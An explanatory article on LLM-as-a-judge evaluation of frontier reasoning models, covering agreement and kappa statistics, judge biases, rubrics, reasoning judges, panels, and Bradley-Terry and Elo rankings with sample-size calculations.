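# Using an AI model as judge to compare the answers of frontier reasoning models, and the limits of doing so

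## Comparing answers when there is no answer key

LLM-as-a-judge is an evaluation method in which one large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, grades the answers of other language models. In a pairwise comparison, the judge model receives a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Researchers and developers use the method mostly for questions without an answer key, because a simple program has nothing to check the answers against and human graders are slow and expensive.

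### The models under comparison

Much of the interest is in comparing frontier reasoning models. A frontier model is among the most capable of its day, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before giving its final answer. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Such reasoning is now standard among frontier models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, lists several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, whose reasoning the user cannot switch off.

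A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* says it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. In a sample record in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens that the model wrote are reasoning. The customer pays for all 1,186 but sees only the other 162. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic provides the raw trace, but both offer a summary. At Anthropic, a second model writes the summary, and the company's newest models omit it unless the programmer asks for it.

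Anyone comparing an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one therefore has little to go on besides the two final answers. Sound advice looks the same whether the model reached it by luck or by careful work. Both companies also let users set how much effort a model spends, so the same model can give a quick answer or a slow one. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture on how developers test their models, warns that longer reasoning raises scores and that comparisons rarely control for its length.

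### Two questions without a key

Arithmetic problems and multiple-choice exams have answer keys, but much of what people ask chatbots for is advice, analysis, plans or arguments, which can have many good answers. Tests with answer keys also distinguish the best models less well than they used to. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores were, according to Lambert, too close to show which one to use, and people found the differences by working with the models.

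For some open-ended questions, practical usefulness matters most. Suppose someone asks: "My mother comes home on Friday after a hip replacement. She lives alone in a second-floor flat with no lift. What should I arrange before then?" A useful answer leaves mother and child better off when they act on it. It would deal with the stairs, put the urgent phone calls first and allow for the short time before Friday. In principle, one could check such an answer by its results, but hardly anyone does.

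The other question calls for nuance: "My father has died and left a private diary. Would it be wrong of me to read it?" No later event will show that an answer was correct. A nuanced answer draws the distinctions that matter to the case, gives opposing considerations their due weight, and sounds only as sure as the reasons allow. The relevant considerations include whether the father left instructions, whether living people appear in the diary, whether anyone can wrong the dead, and whether reading the diary is different from publishing it.

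Usefulness and nuance don't always go together. A brisk "no, go ahead" to the diary question is easy to act on but shallow. A thoughtful essay on the burdens of family care might not tell the person asking the hospital question whom to ring on Thursday. A single verdict of "better" combines the two qualities without showing how much each counted.

### Three possible graders

An answer key is the cheapest grader to run, because a program can extract the final answer from the model's text and check it against the key at almost no cost. The expensive part is writing the questions. Lambert describes how question-writing passed from the internet to graduate students and professors as models improved. Even experts get keys wrong. One item in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter. The official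 answer is oganesson, a synthetic element of which physicists have made about five atoms, and which is probably neither a gas nor noble. Matching is also fragile, since a mismatch in the expected format can drop a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

Before language models could grade answers, researchers tried scoring responses to open questions by counting the words each response shared with a reference answer. This works badly for the hospital question, since two excellent replies might have few words in common.

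People can grade anything they understand, but paying them costs money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid their raters, mostly graduate students, $20 to judge 20 questions, which they estimated at about $35 an hour. At that rate, raters spent less than two minutes on each question, including a follow-up question and both models' replies to it. Carefully reading two long plans from current reasoning models would take longer and cost more.

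The third grader is another model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges whose list prices in April 2026 ran from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens. If a question and two answers come to 3,000 tokens, one comparison costs about 0.05 to 1.5 cents, compared with the dollar that a graduate student earned. This estimate is somewhat low because it leaves out the judge's output. Norman and colleagues also switched off the judges' reasoning, and a judge that reasons for thousands of tokens before each verdict costs a good deal more, though still far less than a person. A model will also return a verdict on any text, including the diary question, whether or not the verdict is worth having.

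### MT-Bench and the first agreement figures

Using AI models as judges caught on in 2023, and a paper by Zheng and colleagues, a team centred on the University of California, Berkeley, did most to establish the practice. The team had noticed that exams with answer keys did not measure something users cared about. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general and academic knowledge, the raw language model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0%. Vicuna-13B, the team's own version of that model with further training on conversations that users had shared, scored 52.1%. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, graded the two on open-ended questions, it gave LLaMA-13B 2.6 out of ten and Vicuna-13B 6.4.

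The judge's scores may reflect a real improvement that the exam could not measure, or they may reflect style. The team's smaller experiments give the second explanation some support. Training a smaller LLaMA model on 3,000 well-chosen conversations raised its score in GPT-4's grading from 2.7 to 5.95, while its exam score rose by only two points. The researchers concluded that the training had taught the model a style that GPT-4 preferred.

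The open-ended questions became a new test called MT-Bench. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, role-play, mathematics and the humanities. In one, the model has to write a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which announced the test that June, listed GPT-4's grades, MMLU scores and a ranking from 42,000 anonymous public votes in separate columns.

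To test whether GPT-4's verdicts were trustworthy, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer all the questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters. They measured how often GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater picked the same answer. On the first round of each conversation, excluding ties, the two agreed 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties counted as a separate verdict, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

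The figures of 85% and 81% became the standard argument for model judges, but they need careful reading. Leaving out ties removed about a third of the votes, presumably the harder ones. It also removed every case in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4's apparent lead over humans also comes partly from how agreement is calculated, as the paper explains. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. A fairer comparison is with how often an individual rater agreed with the majority, which was 90%. GPT-4 came close to that but remained below it.

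Agreement depended on how far apart the two models were, rising from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, such as LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. Frontier models released around the same time are almost always closely matched, so the lower end of that range is the relevant one.

Newer models have overtaken all the models compared in 2023, as well as GPT-4 as a judge. MT-Bench is outdated too, because the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested get such similar results on it that it barely distinguishes weak judges from strong ones. Assessing the accuracy of current judges requires newer evidence, but the methods for measuring agreement are still in use.

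### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed raw agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

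Suppose two raters each pick answer A half the time and answer B half the time, and they agree on 80% of items. By chance, both would pick A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of items and both would pick B on another 25%, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the raters achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. Now suppose each rater picks A 90% of the time. They would then agree by chance on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of items. Raw agreement is still 80%, but kappa falls to about −0.1.

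Applied to the 2023 figures, the formula gives roughly the following, on the assumption that raters use each available verdict equally often.

| First-round answers on MT-Bench | Ties | Raw agreement | Chance | Kappa (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | left out | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Two humans | left out | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 and a human | counted | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Two humans | counted | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |

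Norman and colleagues found a similar drop with their newer judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, so a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the whole gap to chance, which seems wrong because with three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties are the more likely explanation. Their raw figure leaves out the items that human raters called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them, and the third row of the table, which counts ties, almost exactly matches their number. Their advice to report kappa alongside raw agreement is still good, but anyone who quotes either figure should also say how ties were handled.

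### The same verdict and the right verdict

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it is given the same comparison, and valid if that verdict is right. Reliability is easy to measure by running the judge again and checking how often its verdicts match. It is also easy to mistake for quality, but a judge that always picked the first answer would be useless despite being perfectly reliable.

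A judge can be highly repeatable and still prefer answers in one position on the page. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, the highest score of all. The researchers showed it every pair of answers in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but one position won about 69% of the time. Part of the repeatability came from a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, which makes a judge's errors repeatable too.

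Zheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4 judged pairs of very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Adding three worked examples to its instructions raised this consistency to 77.5%, but its agreement with human raters stayed about the same.

A judge still needs some reliability, because if it reverses its verdict on a comparison, at least one verdict must be wrong unless the two answers are equally good. Random variation in its verdicts tends to cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias towards one kind of answer does not.

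Validity is much harder to measure because it requires knowing the right verdict. An answer key can supply that for a sum. For the hospital and diary questions, researchers usually rely on human raters and treat their verdict as the ground-truth label, meaning the verdict that counts as correct when they test a judge. A high kappa against these labels means that the judge reproduces people's choices, which amounts to validity only if the people chose well. Those choices can also change. When a rater in the 2023 study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-4 had corrected the raters or merely persuaded them.

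## How a model judges a pair of answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether model X or model Y answers the hospital question better. The researcher has to decide how to collect the answers, what to show the judge, what "better" means and what to do when the judge gives no clear verdict. Each choice can change the result, so researchers should report these choices along with their results.

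### Preparing the answers

The researcher gives both models the question and records each model's exact version, reasoning effort, any output limit and any tools available to it, such as web search. Longer reasoning alone can raise a score, so readers need these details to interpret a win. Matching the settings is hard because companies define them differently. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, ran each model at its strongest reasoning setting, but warns that these settings are not directly comparable across providers. Some models also adjust how much they reason automatically. Readers can compare the token count and price of each answer.

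The number of attempts also affects the comparison. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Terminal-Bench 4, which tests models on multi-step computer tasks. When each model gets five attempts instead of one, and one success is enough, GPT-6 Astra's score rises by 13.0 percentage points and Claude Fable 5.1's by 20.9. One answer is therefore a small sample of what a model can do. A researcher who keeps the best of several answers should do this for both models and report it.

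Next, the researcher hides who wrote each answer, because a label alone can change the scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story ingredients, all drawn from the same pool of ready-made sentences so that writing style could not affect the scores. Each set was labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". On a seven-point scale, the "your own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points, depending on the criterion, and all ten judges shifted in that direction.

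Real model names also affect judgments. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. Votes for the best answer overall shifted more than detailed ratings did, which suggests that pairwise verdicts are vulnerable to this bias. The usual precaution is to call the texts "first answer" and "second answer" and delete any sentence in which a model names itself. A judge may still recognise a model by its style.

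### Choosing the criteria

If the researcher asks only "Which answer is better?", the judge has to decide what "better" means and may decide differently for each pair. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this situational preference. To reduce it, they had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. Inconsistency between the two orders of presenting a pair fell by 16.1%. Contradictions across a whole set of answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell by 11.0%.

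Telling a judge model what to ignore can do harm. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that when two answers had the same content but only one displayed sources and citation marks, GPT-5.5 chose that one 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. The paper then tested increasingly strict instructions to disregard these features on 100 pairs of answers that did differ in quality. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, but the one displaying sources and citation marks left out or weakened a step in the evidence. Human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

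With no warning about citations, GPT-5.5 picked the complete answer every time. Under the strictest instructions, it did so in 2% of comparisons and called nearly all the rest ties. Those instructions were deliberately extreme, but a milder instruction to put correctness first lowered the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the complete answer to 71.5%. Judges given these instructions could still tell right answers from wrong ones, so a simple accuracy check would have missed the problem. Criteria should therefore include the differences that count as well as those that don't.

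Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by splitting the work between two calls. The first strips out the citations and records what remains, including any missing support, and the second compares the two records. This costs more than five times as much as a single call, and part of the judging already happens in the recording step.

### Showing the answer or the reasoning too

The judge could also see each model's reasoning trace. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with factual questions that have an answer key. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers and got 23.2% of them right. When the same model judged those answers, it accepted 57.8% without the traces and 88.0% with them, because fluent reasoning made wrong answers more convincing.

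Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the traces better. Its agreement with the key rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, mostly because it caught more errors, although it also rejected more correct answers. But on questions that required combining several facts, its agreement fell from 84.6% to 78.4%. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and traces, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

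Researchers often cannot show the judge a frontier model's full reasoning, because OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the raw traces. Showing a full trace from an open model next to a company's summary of its own model's trace would give the judge unequal evidence. Judging only the final answers is the fairer default, and those answers are also what users act on.

### A prompt and an invented example

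A short prompt for the hospital question might read:

> You will read a question and two answers by unnamed authors. Decide which answer would be more useful to the person who asked. A useful answer deals with the most serious obstacle, gives steps the person can take in the time available, and avoids harmful advice. Length and layout matter only if they make the answer easier or harder to act on. Explain the most important difference in two or three sentences, then write only FIRST, SECOND, TIE or NO VERDICT on the final line. Choose TIE if both answers would serve the person equally well, and NO VERDICT if you cannot compare them.

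The question and the two answers follow these instructions. The comparison below is invented.

Model X advises ringing the ward today to ask whether a physiotherapist has watched the mother climb stairs. If she can't manage two floors, the family should ask about a later discharge or a temporary place elsewhere. Model X then suggests arranging a raised toilet seat and finding someone to stay for the first few nights. Model Y writes a much longer guide to recovery, with sections on exercise, diet, blood clots and loneliness. It mentions the stairs near the end and doesn't say whom to call.

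When X's answer comes first, the judge writes that X tackles the obstacle that could make Friday's return impossible, and its verdict is FIRST. The researcher then swaps the answers and starts a new conversation so the judge can't see its earlier verdict. This time the judge writes that Y covers medical risks that X leaves out but that X is easier to act on, and its verdict is TIE.

If the researcher had stopped after one call, X would have won outright. Under a strict rule, a model wins only if it wins in both orders, so this comparison is a tie. Another rule gives one point for a win and half a point for a tie, then averages the two orders, which gives X 0.75 and Y 0.25. Both rules are defensible, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the results. Researchers still need to ask in both orders because even some of the strongest judges that Norman and colleagues tested showed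 order bias.

### Ties, unreadable verdicts and refusals

Without a tie option, a judge has to pick a winner even between two identical answers. Zhao and colleagues distinguish correct ties, between equivalent answers, from reasonable ties, between answers so close that people don't reliably prefer either. A tie on a pair with a clear difference loses information. People chose a tie for 9% of the study's 100 pairs with a real difference. Under the correctness-first instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 42% and DeepSeek V4-Flash for 33%, and few of those ties were on the same pairs as the human ones. A high tie rate may reflect the instructions more than the models being compared.

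A program then reads the verdict from the judge's output. The final line in the prompt above makes this easy. A program that searched the whole explanation might mistake the word "first" in "the first answer is weaker" for the verdict. When the right verdicts are known, the judge's measured accuracy depends on how ties and unreadable outputs are counted. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) therefore reports three figures. If a judge makes 100 comparisons, picks a winner in 80 and is right in 72, its coverage is 80%, its accuracy when it picks a winner is 90%, and its accuracy with ties and unreadable outputs counted as errors is 72%.

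Some calls to the judge return nothing usable. In Grayzel's experiments, under 2% of calls failed on the first attempt, either because the service was temporarily overloaded or because the judge reached its 32,000-token limit while still reasoning. Grayzel reran these calls. Dropping them could have skewed the results, since a judge may be more likely to reach the limit on difficult cases. Published results should include the number of failures and the rule for retries.

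A refusal should be handled differently depending on whether it comes from a model being compared or from the judge. If model X declines to answer the hospital question, the judge should treat the refusal as X's answer and compare it with Y's, because leaving the question out would make X look better than it should. If the judge refuses, it has given no verdict, so the comparison should not be recorded as a tie.

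### Four formats for judging

The prompt above asks for a plain pairwise comparison. A judge can also give each answer a pointwise score, check each answer against a rubric, or use a reference answer when comparing the pair.

| Format | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Small differences between two answers | That both answers are bad |
| Pointwise | That both answers are bad | Small differences, if both answers score 8 out of 10 |
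| Rubric | Which listed criteria an answer meets | Strengths and errors that nobody listed |
| Pairwise with a reference answer | Errors the judge might not find unaided | The merit of a good answer that takes another approach |

Pointwise scores often bunch together. In experiments by Chae and colleagues, two of the ten judges put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring points of the seven-point scale. Buvanesh and colleagues found that, on mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, judges separated correct from incorrect solutions better when they scored several together than when they scored each alone. Feng and colleagues found that a judge's scores often conflict with its own pairwise verdicts.

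A rubric can replace the single score with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge then doesn't have to compare the answers directly or calibrate a numerical scale. For the hospital question, one criterion might be "Does the answer say whom to ask about the stairs?" Such verdicts are easy to inspect, but an answer could meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous suggestion that whoever wrote the rubric didn't foresee.

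The order in which a rubric lists possible scores can also bias a judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges favour scores at particular places in the list. Shuffling the list a few times reduces the resulting error for most models.

Evidence from law favours comparing answers in pairs over scoring them with a rubric. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes an experiment with answers at several levels of quality. Attorneys' pairwise judgments recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely recovered it. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' ordering better when it compared pairs. On US law exams, however, a pairwise judge that used a rubric did about as well as ordinary rubric grading, so the two methods can be combined.

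A reference answer helps most when the judge would struggle to solve the problem itself. Grayzel gave each judge a correct proof along with the proof to be graded. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, then agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, at roughly a hundredth of the price. Grayzel cites a similar study without reference proofs, in which cheap judges trailed frontier ones by about 10% in accuracy. A reference answer is less suited to the diary question, because if it says that reading the diary is wrong, a judge may mark down a careful argument for reading it.

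### Letting the judge reason first

Like the models under comparison, a judge can work through a problem before answering. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps three small Qwen 3 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used RewardBench, a test of answer pairs with the better answer labelled, and showed the judge each pair in both orders. They also tried to improve the judge with reasoning turned off, by adding worked examples, a rubric or a reference answer, or by combining several attempts. The table gives the results for the largest model. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations relative to the plain prompt, averaged over RewardBench's four categories.

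| Qwen 3 4B as judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Several attempts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
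| Judge reasons first | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 percentage points for less than twice the compute. Nearly all the gain came from hard chat comparisons and reasoning tasks, because ordinary chat left little room for improvement. The rubric worked better for safety, probably because it described a proper refusal. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on hard chat and safety.

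These models are tiny by current standards, and later results show a smaller benefit for stronger judges. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with reasoning on and off. Reasoning again helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Larger models benefited less because they already judged well without reasoning. In some of the failures, the judge's reasoning brought in considerations irrelevant to the question.

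Among frontier judges, the evidence is mixed:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human graders on 84.0% of proofs at both its default and its high setting in Grayzel's test, while the cost of grading 200 proofs rose from $7.07 to $28.61. More reasoning made a large difference to GPT-OSS-120B.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, judged long videos in *PlaylistEval* (2026). Its accuracy rose from 51.7% with minimal reasoning to 59.2% at the low setting, but only to 59.7% at the high one.
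- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models generally improved with more effort in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where they checked the work of AI agents operating a computer. At maximum effort, the best of them identified what an agent was trying to do in 97.0% of cases, against 98.4% for humans.

A little reasoning therefore seems worthwhile, while the value of a lot depends on the judge and the task. *OSWorld-Pro* also found that two of the GPT-5.6 models became worse at judging whether a step was feasible when they used more effort, apparently because they overestimated what could be done. The same error could affect judgments of practical advice, such as whether a family can carry out a plan by Friday.

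There is little evidence on questions like the diary one. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of answers about images, found that reasoning helped less with open-ended answers than with problems that have a checkable solution. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B became more consistent at higher effort on a set that included real users' questions, but this doesn't show that it became more accurate.

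A judge can also repeat the comparison several times and take the majority verdict, instead of reasoning for longer. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell how well answers follow instructions. It found that a majority of five verdicts improved the rankings two judges produced, and that going from five to seven added almost nothing. If a judge's errors are independent, voting helps on pairs it usually gets right and hurts on pairs it usually gets wrong. A majority of three verdicts lowers a 30% error rate on a pair to about 22%, but raises a 70% error rate to about 78%. Buvanesh and colleagues, who studied two fairly small models judging their own solutions, estimate that with enough repetition, these consistent mistakes make up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error.

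### How a panel votes

A judge panel puts the same comparison to several models. The simplest way to combine their verdicts is a majority vote. In *SLMJury* (2026), a verdict needs two votes out of three, and a panel without a majority returns "undefined". This can easily happen in pairwise judging, where one judge might choose X, another Y and the third a tie. The researcher has to decide in advance whether to record a tie, leave the comparison out or ask another judge.

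A panel can also require unanimity. Grayzel compared this rule with majority voting, using three cheap judges that graded 1,000 proofs. Of the proofs the panel passed, the share that human graders also passed (precision) was 74.4% under majority voting and 85.5% under unanimity. Of the proofs humans passed, the share that the panel also passed (recall) was 91.2% under majority voting and 77.7% under unanimity. Overall agreement with humans was almost the same, at 86.3% for majority voting and 87.9% for unanimity. In a pairwise comparison, a unanimity rule would declare a winner only when every judge chose it, so there would be fewer winners, but each would be more likely to be correct.

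The size of the majority is also useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends three or four models from different families and uses the share that agree as a measure of confidence, so that a split panel can withhold its verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested two ways of giving some judges more weight: by accuracy, and by the Dawid–Skene method, a 1979 technique that estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Neither helped much, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On one dataset, the panel of nine scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

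Feng and colleagues report a clearer benefit, with panels up to 15% less inconsistent than their best member. The findings are compatible because combining votes can make verdicts more consistent without correcting errors the judges share. Letting the judges debate before voting was riskier. When several copies of a small Qwen model exchanged arguments, inconsistency on easy pairs rose from 0.129 to 0.334 on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger Qwen model also did worse on easy pairs after debating, but better on hard ones.

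A panel of judges may not be worth its price if the researcher already knows which judge is best. On a sample of 200 proofs, the majority vote of Grayzel's panel cost about five times as much as its best judge alone and agreed with humans slightly less often. But on the full 1,000 proofs, a different judge did best. Finding the best judge takes many comparisons with known verdicts, which are scarce for open-ended questions.

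## From single verdicts to a ranking

A single verdict on the hospital question is weak evidence that model X gives better practical advice than model Y, so the researcher repeats the comparison over many questions and combines the verdicts into a number. If there are only two models, the percentage of verdicts that favor X is enough. With twenty models, some pairs may have been compared hundreds of times and others never, so the researcher needs a statistical model that scores all twenty on one scale.

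### Win rates and the Bradley–Terry model

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, usually with each tie counted as half a win. If model X wins 48 comparisons against model Y, loses 32 and ties 20, its win rate is (48 + 10) / 100 = 58%. A win rate means little unless the opponent is named, since 58% against a strong model is a better result than 58% against a weak one.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard solution in 1952. Each model *i* has a strength *s*<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that it beats model *j* depends only on the gap between their strengths:

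$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that is stronger by 1 has a 73% chance. The formula also gives predictions for pairs the judge never compared. If X beats Y 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If Y beats Z at the same odds, X should beat Z at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

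To fit the model, a program looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. It maximises

$$\sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij} \ln P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

where *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times *i* beat *j*. With more than two models this generally takes repeated small corrections. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models by users' choices between two data analyses, mentions several such procedures. The oldest goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. It starts with equal strengths, raises those of models that have won more often than predicted, lowers the others, and stops when each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A model that has won every comparison would end up with infinite strength, so many researchers add a small penalty for extreme values.

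### The Elo scale

Researchers usually publish the strengths on the scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. One unit of Bradley–Terry strength equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_j - E_i)/400}}$$

where *E* is a model's Elo score. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Only the gaps have a meaning, because adding 100 points to every score changes no prediction. Someone therefore has to fix the zero point. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, did so by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114. The site is now called Arena.

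Chess federations update a player's rating after each game, which suits people whose skill changes over time. The skill of a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, and updating its score after each comparison would make the final score depend on the order of the comparisons. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, avoids this by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all votes at once. Many "Elo scores" for AI models are Bradley–Terry scores calculated this way.

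Neither formula has a place for ties. *SciArena* enters every vote twice and splits the ties, so that each counts as half a win for both models. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which uses a judge to rank models on visual creativity, leaves ties out of the fit and reports them separately. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, use a formula that Roger Davidson published in 1970, which gives ties a probability of their own:

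$$P(i \text{ wins}) : P(\text{tie}) : P(j \text{ wins}) = e^{d/2} : \nu : e^{-d/2}$$

Here *d* is the gap in strength and *ν* is the pair's tendency to tie.

How ties are counted affects the score. With 48 wins, 32 losses and 20 ties, X leads by 56 Elo points if ties count as half wins and by 70 if they are left out. Davidson's formula also gives 70 for a single pair, but in a larger ranking it can count frequent ties as evidence that two models are close.

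### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose X wins 60 of 100 independent comparisons with Y and there are no ties. Its lead is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(60/40), or about 70 Elo points. The standard error of the win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from 50.4% to 69.6%, or about 3 to 144 Elo points, so X may be only barely better than Y.

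*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many comparisons a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, while accepting a 5% risk of declaring a lead that doesn't exist. The table adds Elo equivalents, and its last two rows extend the calculation to closer pairs.

| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Comparisons needed, without ties |
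|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 37 |
| 60% | 70 | 153 |
| 55% | 35 | 617 |
| 52% | 14 | about 3,860 |
| 51% | 7 | about 15,450 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. At the prices estimated earlier, 15,450 verdicts from a judge that doesn't reason first would cost between about $8 and $230, which is affordable, but thousands of good questions are harder to find. For most users, detecting so small a lead would also be wasted effort, since a model that gives the better answer 51% of the time is hardly worth switching to.

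In a ranking of many models, the intervals usually overlap, so Arena publishes a "rank spread" with each position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Suppose a model's interval runs from 1,490 to 1,510, and its four rivals' intervals are 1,520–1,540, 1,495–1,515, 1,468–1,492 and 1,440–1,460. Its rank could be from second to fourth.

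Large numbers of votes don't always settle which model ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the leader on Chatbot Arena. The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, so losing as many at random would rarely change the leader, but the result shows that the top models were very close.

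### Several verdicts on one question

The sample sizes above apply to independent comparisons. Asking a judge five times about the same two answers to the hospital question doesn't give five independent pieces of evidence about the models. If X's answer happens to include something useful about hip replacements, that helps X in all five verdicts. Verdicts on the same two answers in both orders, or from several members of a judge panel, aren't independent either.

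A standard formula shows the cost. If each question receives *m* verdicts with a correlation of *ρ* between them, *n* verdicts are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take the 60 wins in 100 again, but suppose they come from 20 questions with five verdicts each and a correlation of 0.5. The 100 verdicts are then worth about 33. The interval widens from 3–144 Elo points to between −46 and 206, and the researcher can no longer tell which model is better.

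The remedy is to treat each question, with all its verdicts, as one unit. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* does this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. A program draws questions at random, allowing repeats, and refits the ranking to all the verdicts on them. After many rounds, the spread of each model's scores gives its uncertainty interval. Drawing individual verdicts instead would make the intervals too narrow.

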